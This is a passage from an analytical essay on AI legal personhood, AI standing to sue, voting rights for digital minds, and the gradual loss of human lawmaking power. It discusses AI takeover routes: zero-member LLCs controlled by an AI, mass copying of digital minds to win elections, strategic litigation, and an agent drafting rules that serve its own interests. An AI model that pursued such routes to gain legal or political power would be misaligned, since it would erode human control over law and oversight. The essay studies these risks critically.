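The model also treats humanity as one player and AI systems as another, but governments, companies and AI systems might all have rivals of their own kind. An AI system that traded peacefully with one country could help it attack another. The model is more useful for showing how rights could change incentives than for predicting that they would bring peace.

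The main danger for lawmaking is that rich AI systems could buy influence. Salib and Goldstein propose forbidding them to invest in political influence or weapons, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. They would also require disclosures to regulators and punish violations severely. They take no firm position on political rights, noting that in many countries foreign companies and immigrants have secure property and contract rights but cannot vote.

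A government could tax AI systems so heavily that their property rights became nearly worthless, so an AI system with property would have a reason to care who writes the tax laws. It could pursue that interest through human business partners who share it, and a ban on political spending by AI systems would not obviously stop those partners from lobbying.

### Rights for the AI system's own sake

Others argue for rights to protect the interests of AI systems themselves. Some systems may come to have experiences, or interests of another kind, and a being whose interests matter morally deserves protection from serious harm. That protection means little unless someone can enforce it, so on this view the law should give such systems legal personality, or at least let someone sue on their behalf.

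Experts disagree about the first of these claims, and no accepted test can settle it. The last step is also open to question, because prosecutors enforce cruelty laws even though animals have no legal personality. But, as Salib and Goldstein point out, factory farming is legal and widespread, so duties imposed on people can fail to prevent a great deal of suffering.

Alexander and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems have any welfare. They expect people to try to marry companion robots, leave them money or free them from their owners, and they think courts will struggle to handle such cases consistently while AI systems remain property. They distinguish the legal personality of a company, which the law creates and can end, from that of a human being, which the law merely recognises. A state may not withdraw the basic rights that come with the human kind,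 such as freedom from slavery. They tentatively favour the human kind for a small class of future AI systems, and would keep current chatbots as property.

Recognising AI systems as persons of the human kind would be much harder to reverse than giving them company-like status. A legislature that gave company-like status to the wrong systems could take it away, but if it recognised them as persons of the human kind, it would have accepted that it had no power to undo the decision. Such recognition is also usually the first step towards citizenship and the vote.

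Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, concludes that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He rejects the comparison with companies because a company is a group of people, and its decisions can be traced back to them. If a driverless car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could say that the car should pay for the injuries it caused, but the car would own nothing.

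A Canadian tribunal dealt with a similar excuse in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline denied responsibility. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay.

Safety is another worry. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the Guardian that giving AI systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", according to *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*. In reply, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts routinely balance one party's rights against another's, and that there would be no substantive legal obstacle to an off-switch.

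American law supports this reply in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize food they thought was rotten and give the owner a hearing afterwards. Officials could pause a dangerous AI system in the same way, which would risk less irreversible harm than destroying it. The reply is less reassuring when there is no emergency, because a company that wanted to retire a system because it had a better one might have to persuade a judge first.

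### How companies gained a political voice

The history of companies suggests that private rights can lead to political ones. In the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819, the U.S. Supreme Court called a corporation an "artificial being, invisible, intangible", but held that New Hampshire could not rewrite the college's charter because the Constitution protected it as a contract. In 1886 the Court treated railway companies as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which Congress had written after the Civil War to protect freed slaves.

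Corporations gained political rights much later. The Supreme Court protected corporate spending on referendums in *Bellotti* in 1978, and independent corporate spending on elections in *Citizens United* in 2010. In 2014 it held in *Hobby Lobby* that a statute protecting a "person's" religious exercise covered closely held companies, partly because federal law counts companies as persons unless the context suggests otherwise. A legislature that called AI systems "persons" could therefore give them rights under many other statutes without considering each one.

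Companies gained these rights from judges, and no legislature voted to give them free speech. But AI systems may not follow the same path. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court described companies as associations of citizens, which an AI system is not. Congress also bans most foreign nationals from spending money on American elections. The Court affirmed a decision upholding that ban in 2012, and Congress could try to defend a similar ban on spending by AI systems.

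Courts could still protect AI-generated speech for the sake of the people who hear it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. The federal judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. If higher courts protected AI output on that basis, AI-generated political messages could gain constitutional protection even if the AI system itself had no rights.

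### A company with no human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that an AI system may not need rights of its own because it can use a company's. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) began with software that could earn and spend bitcoins without a bank account. Bayern's method uses an American limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes the method in four steps.

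1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, which requires the company to do whatever an AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers the AI system's hardware and any intellectual property in it to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The AI system would still have no legal personality, but the company would, and the AI system would make the company's decisions. The company could sign contracts, own property and sue. Regulators could still act against it, and the state could try to dissolve it.

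Most of the controversy is about the fourth step. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, argues that courts would not let a company continue after its last member left, because this would defeat the purpose of the statutes. Many states base their LLC laws on a model act that dissolves a company after 90 days without members, and lawyers can dispute whether an operating agreement may override that rule.

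As a fallback, Bayern suggests that the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would still have a member, but no human would belong to either. One permissive state might be enough, because American states generally let the law of the state where a company was formed govern its internal affairs. LoPucki (2018) agrees in *Algorithmic Entities* that the method works, but warns, in a passage Bayern quotes, that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting it.

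No court is known to have ruled on the method, so its validity is uncertain. Bayern's practical argument is stronger. On an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. A company with a single human member who approved everything an AI system proposed is clearly legal, and it would give the system nearly as much influence as a company with no members. Such a company could already hire lobbyists, fund political advertising and bring test cases.

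Having a human member makes the arrangement easier to reverse, because the member can rewrite the operating agreement or dismiss the AI system. If the founder leaves and the company has no other members, nobody inside it can do either, and people would have to rely on regulators or courts.

### The law in late 2026

The best-known official proposal for giving AI legal personality came from the European Parliament. In February 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for paying for damage they caused. According to Alexander and colleagues, 285 political leaders, researchers and other experts objected in an open letter the following year. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on the people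 and companies that supply and use AI systems.

Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. Chesterman calls this a publicity stunt and describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a silicone face.

Courts have declined to treat AI systems as inventors or authors. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tried to patent an invention and copyright an image that he said his AI systems had created. Federal appeals courts ruled in 2022 that the Patent Act requires a human inventor and ruled in 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Both decisions interpret statutes, so Congress could change the result with an ordinary law.

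Several American states have gone further and ruled out AI personality in general. Idaho did so first, in 2022, with a statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, which provides that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" shall "not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, a survey of such bills, traces these early laws largely to opposition to rights for rivers and other parts of nature, while later bills focus on AI.

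The survey found bills in 12 states, many with nearly identical wording, and almost no organised opposition. Some supporters of the bills believe only humans bear the image of God, while others worry about children becoming attached to chatbots or companies blaming their software for harm. Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the Oklahoma House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

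In April 2026 the Tennessee legislature passed a bill that excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". The votes were 26–6 in the Senate and 93–2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The bill went to the governor on April 15 and was still awaiting his signature on April 26. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* lists Tennessee among the four states whose bills have passed, although in late June The Regulatory Review still described the bill as pending.

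Ohio's unusually specific bill would deny AI systems legal personality and also prevent them from acting as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. The ban on AI managers could affect Bayern's method, in which an AI system runs an LLC. Most of the other bans seem not to affect it. Idaho's statute, for instance, preserves the legal status of companies that state law already recognised. The LLC is the legal person, so the AI system running it doesn't need the status that Idaho denies it.

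### What a ban prevents

A ban mainly prevents judges from creating AI personality case by case. Otherwise, a state court might let a robot inherit a house, and another court might later build on that ruling, without any legislator voting on the principle. Under a ban, supporters of AI personality have to win a public vote in both chambers and overcome any veto by the governor. This is a real obstacle, and it leaves the decision with officials whom voters can remove.

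A later legislature can normally repeal a statutory ban on AI personality by a simple majority, so The Regulatory Review overstates the effect of these laws when it objects that they close the question permanently. A vote of 94–2 shows how little support AI personality has today, but it is weaker evidence of the views of a legislature elected by people who grew up with AI companions. A state that wanted stronger protection could put the ban in its constitution, which typically requires voters' approval to amend.

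A state ban such as Idaho's also cannot stop another state from recognising AI systems as legal persons, or Congress from creating a federal status that would override the ban. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* calls the bans premature and would prefer legislators to clarify who pays when AI causes harm. Its objection is strongest against declarations that AI cannot be conscious, since a vote cannot settle a scientific question. A ban on legal personality is easier to defend as a default, because it decides only how the law will treat AI systems until a legislature changes the rule.

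### What an AI system could do with standing

The right to sue would give AI systems a way to influence law without a vote or a seat in a legislature. Most of their lawsuits might be about ordinary business, as in Kolt's example of an AI agent that buys market data and sues when the supplier fails to deliver. Today the agent's owner would have to bring that case. But any claimant whose case reaches an appeals court can lead the court to set a precedent, and an AI system could be unusually good at choosing cases that would do so.

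Unlike most borrowers who sue a lender, an AI system that sued mainly to establish a legal rule could refuse every settlement offer, wait for years and lose many times. Suppose it brought the same claim in all 12 regional federal appeals courts, and each had a 10% chance of accepting it. If the courts decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept it would be about 72%. In practice they read one another's rulings, so the real figure would probably be lower. Still, a single success would create a disagreement among the courts that the Supreme Court might resolve.

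A human advocacy group would need a willing claimant in each region, but copies of an AI system that did business nationwide might have suitable claims in all of them. Courts could respond by combining similar cases, raising fees or penalising repetitive claims, as they already do with people who sue too often.

Congress could probably let AI systems sue in federal court. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises because no statute authorised it. But the court saw nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from authorising suits in an animal's name, since companies and ships already appear in court under their own names. If Congress let human guardians bring cases for AI systems, whoever chose the guardians would gain much of the resulting influence.

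Constitutional claims by AI systems could limit legislatures most, because a legislature cannot reverse a constitutional ruling with an ordinary statute. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a "person's" property without due process of law. If courts decided that the word covered AI systems, as they did for railway companies, an AI system could challenge a special tax or a law allowing officials to confiscate its computing power. Even a law repealing the property rights of AI systems might lead to claims that the state had taken their property without compensation.

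States faced a similar problem after *Dartmouth College*, and they began to include clauses in company charters and general laws that let the legislature amend or repeal them later. A statute giving private-law rights to AI systems could include the same kind of clause. This would make the decision easier to reverse, but it would give AI systems less reason to trust that their rights would last. Salib and Goldstein's case for granting those rights depends on that trust.

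## Votes and seats for digital minds

An AI system that could sue would still have to persuade a judge, but one that could vote in elections or sit in a legislature would have some formal authority over the law. No country lets software vote, and election laws typically limit voting to adult citizens.

Countries differ in how hard it would be to give digital minds the vote. Britain's Parliament could do it with an ordinary Act. Germany would need at least a constitutional amendment. Its Constitutional Court ruled in 1990 that even foreign residents could not vote in local elections, because state power comes from the German people. American states set most voter qualifications, but human voters could argue that AI votes diluted their own. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres" when it required state electoral districts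 to have roughly equal populations.

### The argument for a vote

Political philosophers disagree about who is entitled to a say in a democracy. Some say everyone who must obey its laws, and others say everyone whose interests the laws affect. Either answer can support an argument for digital minds:

1. Everyone who is subject to a law, or whose interests it affects, should have a say in making it.
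2. Some digital minds may be subject to the law, or have interests that it affects.
3. Those digital minds should therefore have a say in making it.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary digital mind that a company has modelled closely on a human brain. Laws and markets govern her life, but she cannot vote, own property or make a contract. The company does not let her form political views, in case they annoy customers. The paper argues that this plausibly wrongs her, because a rational being with her abilities has a strong interest in having a say in the rules she lives under.

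Current AI systems have no legal duties, but O'Keefe's proposal would give them such duties without any rights. A being that must obey the law but has no part in making it is the standard example of someone with a claim to vote.

Formal legal duties may not be enough, however. New Zealand's Whanganui River is a legal person, but it cannot obey the law. Some philosophers therefore require that a being be able both to follow the law and to recognise its authority. An AI agent that reads a statute and adjusts its behaviour seems to meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because it requires a moral judgment that the law is legitimate, and an agent might obey only because its developer trained it to.

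The other version of the argument, based on interests, has the opposite problem of including too much. Laws affect viruses and chess programs, and both have goals in a loose sense. Supporters usually avoid this result by counting only interests that matter morally, which for most of them means the interests of beings that can feel.

A different argument is based on competence. In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks whether AI systems might in some contexts meet the usual justifications for voting rights better than people do, for instance by processing more information or by representing future generations. This argument would not require the AI to have interests of its own. But the same reasoning would support extra votes for well-educated people, which John Stuart Mill proposed in the nineteenth century and democracies have since rejected. A well-informed AI system can also advise voters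 without having a vote itself.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise is too broad. Tourists must obey local laws, children live under them for 18 years, and a country's trade policy can ruin farmers abroad, but none of these people can vote there. Supporters can reply that tourists vote at home and children grow up, whereas a digital mind might be excluded permanently. That is a good reply for a mind like Emma, but the premise only supports "a say", which could mean less than an equal vote.

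The second premise depends on whether digital minds have experiences, which nobody knows how to test. Asking them would not settle it. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that 11.5% of digital minds would systematically deny having experiences they did have. A chatbot without any experiences can also claim to have them.

The argument that people should give a possible mind the benefit of the doubt works well for protection from cruelty, but less well for the vote. Protecting a machine that feels nothing does little harm. Letting it vote does more, because every vote cast by something without interests reduces the weight of everyone else's and gives whoever built it a larger share of power.

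The public may draw a similar distinction. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected that, ten years after the first digital mind appeared, 60% of citizens would believe in digital minds, 50% would support basic protection from harm, and 30% would support civil rights beyond that. These are median guesses from about 50 people about future attitudes, and "civil rights" need not include voting. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public more directly about an AI they were confident had experiences. But it put voting in the same item as free expression, citizenship and contracts, so someone who agreed might have supported only some of them.

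Even a mind that clearly had interests might have preferences that its manufacturer chose. A company could train a million minds to care deeply about low taxes on data centres, and each would vote sincerely. Parents and schools shape people's politics too, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that a programmer has no neutral default, since building a mind means giving it some preferences. But a company, unlike a parent, could test how a mind would vote before deciding whether to create it, and could make a million identical copies.

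A more promising reply is that a mind's starting values matter less than its freedom to revise them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* discusses Sun Probe, a hypothetical conscious spacecraft whose makers gave it an overwhelming desire to dive into the sun and collect data. The paper doubts that this desire justifies the mission, partly because the makers may have given Sun Probe no chance to reconsider. One could likewise give the vote only to minds that are free to change their politics. This condition conflicts with safety, because developers want a powerful system's values to stay as they set them. The AI systems that are safest to create might therefore have the weakest claim to be independent voters.

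Owners could also control how their AI systems voted. In the eighteenth century the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications for voters by arguing that the very poor had "no will of their own" and would vote as their masters wished. The eventual answer was to keep the poor on the electoral roll and make the ballot secret, as Britain did in 1872. But a secret ballot would not protect a digital mind, because its owner could copy it the day before the election, show the copy the ballot paper and see what it chose. An owner who disliked the answer could retrain the original or switch it off. Digital minds would need freedom from ownership before they could vote freely, a much larger legal change than adding them to the electoral roll.

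*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The right to vote is the clearest example.

### The copying problem

If a country overcame these objections and gave one vote to every qualifying digital mind, the number of digital voters could grow as fast as someone could supply the hardware, because a digital mind can copy itself and each copy is an adult from the start, whereas a human voter takes 18 years to raise.

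If a country has 10 million human voters and gives the vote to 1,000 digital minds that double in number every month, the digital minds will become the majority of voters in the fourteenth month.

| Months after enfranchisement | Digital voters | What they could do if they all voted the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Decide a near tie |
| 8 | 256,000 | Reverse a human vote of 51% to 49% |
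| 13 | 8,192,000 | Win with the support of just over 9% of humans |
| 14 | 16,384,000 | Win without any human votes |

Human control is in danger well before the fourteenth month. In the eighth month, the digital minds could already overturn a 51–49 result among 10 million people, which is a margin of 200,000 votes. Starting with a single digital mind would delay their majority only until the twenty-fourth month.

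The supply of hardware might not grow fast enough, since 14 doublings require about 16,000 times as much of it. But even if the minds doubled only once a year, they would outnumber human voters in the fourteenth year, before a child born on the day they were enfranchised was old enough to vote.

An age limit of 18 would help if it were measured in calendar years. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be able to think at least thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, a digital mind would live through 18 subjective years in less than a week. But many digital minds might exist only briefly before their owners replaced them with newer versions, so a limit in calendar years could exclude nearly all of them for life.

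A digital majority could also vote to change how wealth is distributed. Suppose the country pays each of its 10 million human voters a basic income of $10,000 a year, at a cost of $100 billion. If digital minds gained an equal claim and the budget stayed the same, the annual payment would fall to about $3,800 each by the fourteenth month and $94 by the twentieth. Humans could not live on that, though digital minds might. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would entitle such a majority to control the welfare system and even the rules of property.

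They do not conclude that digital minds should never vote. They argue that if people could copy themselves exactly, they would change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". A rule that would be fair for such people might also be fair for digital minds. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds.

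### Ways to limit digital votes

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies of themselves might have to share a single vote with the copies. The original 1,000 minds and all their descendants would then keep 1,000 votes between them, so copying would no longer bring any political advantage. By the fourteenth month, each copy would have one 16,384th of a vote.

The rule gets harder to defend as the copies grow apart. After ten years, a copy that has worked in a hospital may have little in common with one that has managed a port, and human twins don't have to share a vote. A comment in *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, an online discussion about simulated human minds, points out that a society must either restrict copying severely or leave most copies without a vote. A manufacturer could also get around the rule by training new minds from scratch, each with its own vote.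 An official would have to decide when a mind was different enough to count as new, and those decisions could settle elections.

Giving all digital minds together a fixed share of the vote avoids this question. Suppose the law gives them 20% of the total vote, however many of them there are, and humans cast the other 80%. In a two-party election, party A wins 55% of the human vote, which gives it 44% of the total and party B 36%. If the digital minds all support party B, it wins by 56% to 44%.

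A lower cap on digital minds' share of the vote reduces the size of the human majority they can overrule, but they can still decide close elections.

| Digital share of the total vote | Human majority needed to defeat a united digital bloc |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 50.5% |
| 5% | More than 52.6% |
| 10% | More than 55.6% |
| 20% | More than 62.5% |

The effect is stronger in a legislature, where members of a party usually vote together. If three parties hold 44, 36 and 20 of 100 seats, any two can pass a law and none can pass one alone, so the party with 20 seats is as useful a partner as the party with 44. Small human parties already have this advantage, and voters mostly accept it. A digital bloc would be more worrying if it came from one company's model, because one training decision could change how the whole 20% votes. If digital voters disagreed with one another as much as humans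 do, their votes would largely cancel out.

A third option is to let only humans vote, but appoint people to speak for digital minds. American territories similarly send delegates to the House of Representatives who can introduce bills, speak in debates and vote in committee, but cannot vote on a bill's final passage. A delegate could expose a cruel practice without giving digital minds the power to decide elections. But digital minds would depend on human goodwill for everything else. Residents of Washington DC, who have the same kind of delegate, have complained about their position for decades. And if AI companies chose the delegate for digital minds, the companies would gain an official spokesperson.

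A separate chamber would give digital minds power without letting them outvote humans in the existing one. Its power would depend on what it could block. If every law needed its approval, it could block the repeal of any rule that suited its members, including the rule that created the chamber. A power to delay would be safer. The British House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them alone. If the chamber could veto only laws about digital minds, the two chambers would often argue about which laws qualified, because laws on subjects such as electricity prices and copyright affect digital minds too.

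Shulman and Bostrom also consider designing digital minds to be safe voters. A large majority of contented digital minds might want to uphold human rights and pass that commitment on to the minds they create. This could protect people even after they could no longer outvote digital minds. But developers could use the same technique to build minds loyal to a company or a government, and ordinary voters would have to trust experts to tell the difference.

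Human-only voting with appointed delegates is the easiest of these schemes to reverse, because digital minds would have no votes to use against a repeal. Under any of the other schemes, they could use the powers they had been given to resist one.

### Companies that already vote

Some voting systems already give a role to non-human entities. The best known is in the City of London, the capital's central financial district, which has its own local council. The district has about 6,800 residents and more than 650,000 workers, according to the BBC's *The City*. In 2024 it had more than 13,700 business voters and about 6,500 resident voters, so roughly two-thirds of the electorate came from businesses and other organisations.

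Under the UK Parliament's *City of London (Ward Elections) Act 2002*, companies appoint people to vote rather than voting themselves. The number of appointees depends on how many people work at the premises. A company with up to nine workers appoints one voter, and one with 50 workers appoints ten. Larger companies appoint one more for every additional 50 workers, so a company with 500 appoints 19. The appointees must normally have worked for the company in the City for the past year, and as a group they should reflect the make-up of its workforce. Each has only one vote in City elections and casts it in secret.

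An AI system that ran a company with 500 human employees could pick the company's 19 voters, within these limits, but could not see how they voted. A company with no human workers would probably get no voters, because the Act requires it to occupy its premises through someone's "personal physical presence". An AI system could not stand for the council either. Candidates must be at least 18 and hold British, Irish, Commonwealth or certain kinds of EU citizenship, according to the City of London Corporation's *City of London Elections Frequently Asked Questions*.

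The formula rewards companies for splitting up. If the 500 employees worked for 100 companies with five workers each, the companies could appoint 100 voters instead of 19. AI could make the paperwork cheap, but each company would still need its own premises, and a real person would still cast each vote by secret ballot.

Some Delaware towns, including the small beach communities of Fenwick Island and Henlopen Acres, have let companies or trusts that own property there vote in local elections. The vote belongs to the entity, which authorises a person to cast it. In a 2018 referendum on borrowing in the city of Newark, Delaware, one property manager voted 31 times on behalf of 31 companies. Newark then changed its rules. In 2023 the city council of Seaford, Delaware, voted to let companies and trusts vote in its elections, but the state legislature, which had to approve the change, ended that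 year's session without doing so.

An AI-run company could use a rule like Fenwick Island's more easily than the City of London's. The company would need to own property in the town and authorise a person to cast the vote the AI system had chosen. The cost of property limits how often anyone could repeat this, unless the town let several companies each own part of the same plot. The companies would also gain little, since these councils decide matters such as zoning and parking. But a dozen companies could decide an election in a town with a few hundred voters.

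The Supreme Court has accepted something similar on a larger scale. In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), it upheld a California water district's rules that only landowners could vote and that owners of more valuable land got more votes. One farming company had enough votes to choose a majority of the board. The Court relied on the district's narrow purpose of storing and distributing water for farming, so the case gives little support to letting corporations vote for a state legislature. Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented, called the idea of corporations voting in a system of political representation grotesque.

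### Candidates who promise to obey an AI

A person can also hold a seat on an AI system's behalf. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve" and won 179 votes. Voters could talk to a chatbot version of him, which turned their concerns into policies. Local volunteers were to approve the policies before he voted for them.

Victor Miller went further that year when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let VIC, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, make all his decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that an AI system could not run for office because only qualified voters may. Miller appeared on the ballot under his own name and won 327 votes in the primary. During the campaign, OpenAI shut down the first version of VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning. Had Miller won, an unelected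 company could have shut down the chatbot making the mayor's decisions partway through his term.

In 2025 a small Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, won no seats in that year's elections and then announced that an AI system would become its leader. A doctoral student was to assist the system, which would allocate the party's resources and leave members free to take their own positions.

These candidates did badly, but they were novelty acts with early chatbots, so their results are weak evidence of how a serious candidate would do later. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which AI systems are much better than people at debating, avoiding scandals and talking to constituents. They cannot stand for election at first, so they officially advise human politicians who all but promise to "rubber stamp" their advice. This arrangement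 would require no change in the law. Some countries later let the systems run for office themselves.

### Why nobody can enforce the promise

Endacott's promise to vote as his system directed would have been legal but unenforceable. In most democracies, legislators are free to vote as they choose. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of this freedom in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgment as well as his hard work. Under Germany's Basic Law, members of parliament are not bound by orders or instructions, and France's constitution voids any binding mandate. If a British voter sued an MP for ignoring an AI system, the courts would refuse to hear the case, because they may not question proceedings in Parliament.

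American law leads to much the same result for Congress. Missouri voters instructed their members of Congress to support term limits and ordered officials to label disobedient candidates on the ballot. The Supreme Court struck down the measure in *Cook v. Gralike* (2001). A state that tried to make its members of Congress follow an AI system would face the same problem.

Legislators are free to vote as they choose, so a promise to follow an AI system is unenforceable but lawful to keep. A legislator may follow a party leader, a spouse, an opinion poll or a coin toss without having to justify it in court. Following an AI system is equally lawful, provided nobody pays the member to do it, which could be bribery. Krell's proposed amendment to California's constitution, which would invalidate laws made by replacing human decisions with AI, might apply to such a member. But someone would have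 to prove that the member had stopped exercising judgment, and a member who reads the AI's reasons and agrees with them every time is arguably still exercising it.

The member can therefore end the arrangement easily, but it is hard for anyone else to control. A member who dislikes one of the AI's answers can ignore it, and voters who dislike the result can choose someone else at the next election. But voters may find it difficult to know what they are voting for, because the developer can at any time update the model a candidate has promised to follow.

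### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania has given an AI chatbot, Diella, the title of minister but not a minister's legal powers. The government's digital agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later raised it to ministerial rank (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*). Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella in September 2025 as a way to remove corruption from public contracts.

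The president's decree on Albania's new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister, but gave that minister, Diella, no authority of its own. Albania's constitution lets anyone eligible for parliament become a minister, and only citizens are eligible. Members of parliament objected that a minister must be a citizen and a human being, according to *Albanië, van harte! Premier*, a mocking item on the Dutch blog GeenStijl. The decree avoids part of this objection because Rama is formally the responsible official. He therefore cannot blame a colleague if Diella recommends a contract and the choice is corrupt or illegal.

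Diella was meant to fight corruption, but by September 2026 investigators were looking into the agency that built it over an alleged scheme to rig public tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation concerns people at the agency and does not show that Diella rigged anything. It does undermine the claim that software removes corruption from a process, since the people who build and maintain the software can influence its recommendations. Rama defended the project at the United Nations that month, saying he created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

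Diella has no vote in parliament, but a second plan of Rama's comes closer to lawmaking than awarding contracts does. In October 2025 he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning an AI assistant for each of his Socialist Party's members of parliament. The assistants were to follow debates, keep records and suggest how members should respond to the opposition. Albania's constitution also frees members of parliament from binding instructions, so each of them could ignore the advice. If most of them came to rely on it, whoever maintained the assistants would influence most of the party's 83 votes in a parliament of 140.

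## Whether lawful steps can add up to a loss of human lawmaking power

Rama's assistants would give AI influence over a parliament without changing who may vote in it. Software that drafts bills or helps judges has a similar kind of influence, and a legislature could put a stop to any one of these uses. The argument for worrying about them together has five premises:

1. A law-following AI, which obeys the law even when its user wants otherwise, obeys the law as amended.
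2. The rules of change, by which a legal system lets people make and repeal its laws, work the same way whoever inspired an amendment.
3. AI influence on drafting, advice, interpretation and membership of lawmaking bodies is lawful, or lawmakers could make it so.
4. Such influence builds up and is hard to withdraw.
5. Enough of it would make it possible to rewrite the law against human interests.

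If all five claims are true, people could lose control of the law without any AI system breaking it. The first three are mostly about how law works now. The last two are forecasts, and most of the disagreement is about them.

### Legal disempowerment

Kolt uses the term "legal disempowerment" for the risk that law and AI agents reshape each other until people have little part in the result. Plans to control AI through law resemble what the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called "law taming code", the use of law to make the internet easier to regulate. Lessig could assume that people wrote both the law and the code, but AI agents now write some of each. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported in December 2025 that the agent had written all of his contributions to its code in the previous 30 days. Anthropic also credits several Claude models with helping to write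 the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. As Kolt observes, the models got this role because people invited them, not because they schemed to get it.

Kolt sees a circularity in this, because a rule restrains a system less reliably if the system helped write it. Companies are a partial precedent. They lobby over the rules that apply to them, and Kolt considers the law's record of restraining them mixed. Tobacco companies, for example, influenced policy for decades, but many legislatures eventually restricted them because people outside the industry could gather evidence, read the rules and demand better ones.

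People could lose that ability if AI agents produced most of the law. Kolt warns that new rules might appear faster than anyone could learn them, and that judgments might depend on reasoning people cannot follow. The circularity is therefore a matter of degree, and it does little harm while people outside the process understand the rules well enough to object.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why governments might let this happen. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for most of its work would need its citizens less. The paper compares such a state to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and can more easily ignore the public.

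In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, elections continue and public services may even improve, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In absolute disempowerment, citizens cannot understand the law without AI, and the state treats human decisions as a source of error or a security risk. Neither outcome requires a power-seeking AI system, because the state as a whole could become less responsive to its citizens even if every system did what its user asked.

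The comparison with oil states has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and it still is one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. A state's need for its citizens' work may therefore matter more for winning political rights than for keeping them, but this is so far untested in a democracy where most people are out of work.

### Drift, deliberate influence and human factions

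People could lose influence over the law without anyone intending it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as the result of local decisions to delegate accumulating, many of them rational. An aide who uses a chatbot to save an afternoon or a judge who uses one to clear a backlog does not mean to give up any control of the law.

AI could deliberately influence lawmaking only if a system pursued its own aims through the law, as in Kolt's example of an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency rules to make its own transactions easier. No law is publicly known to have come about this way.

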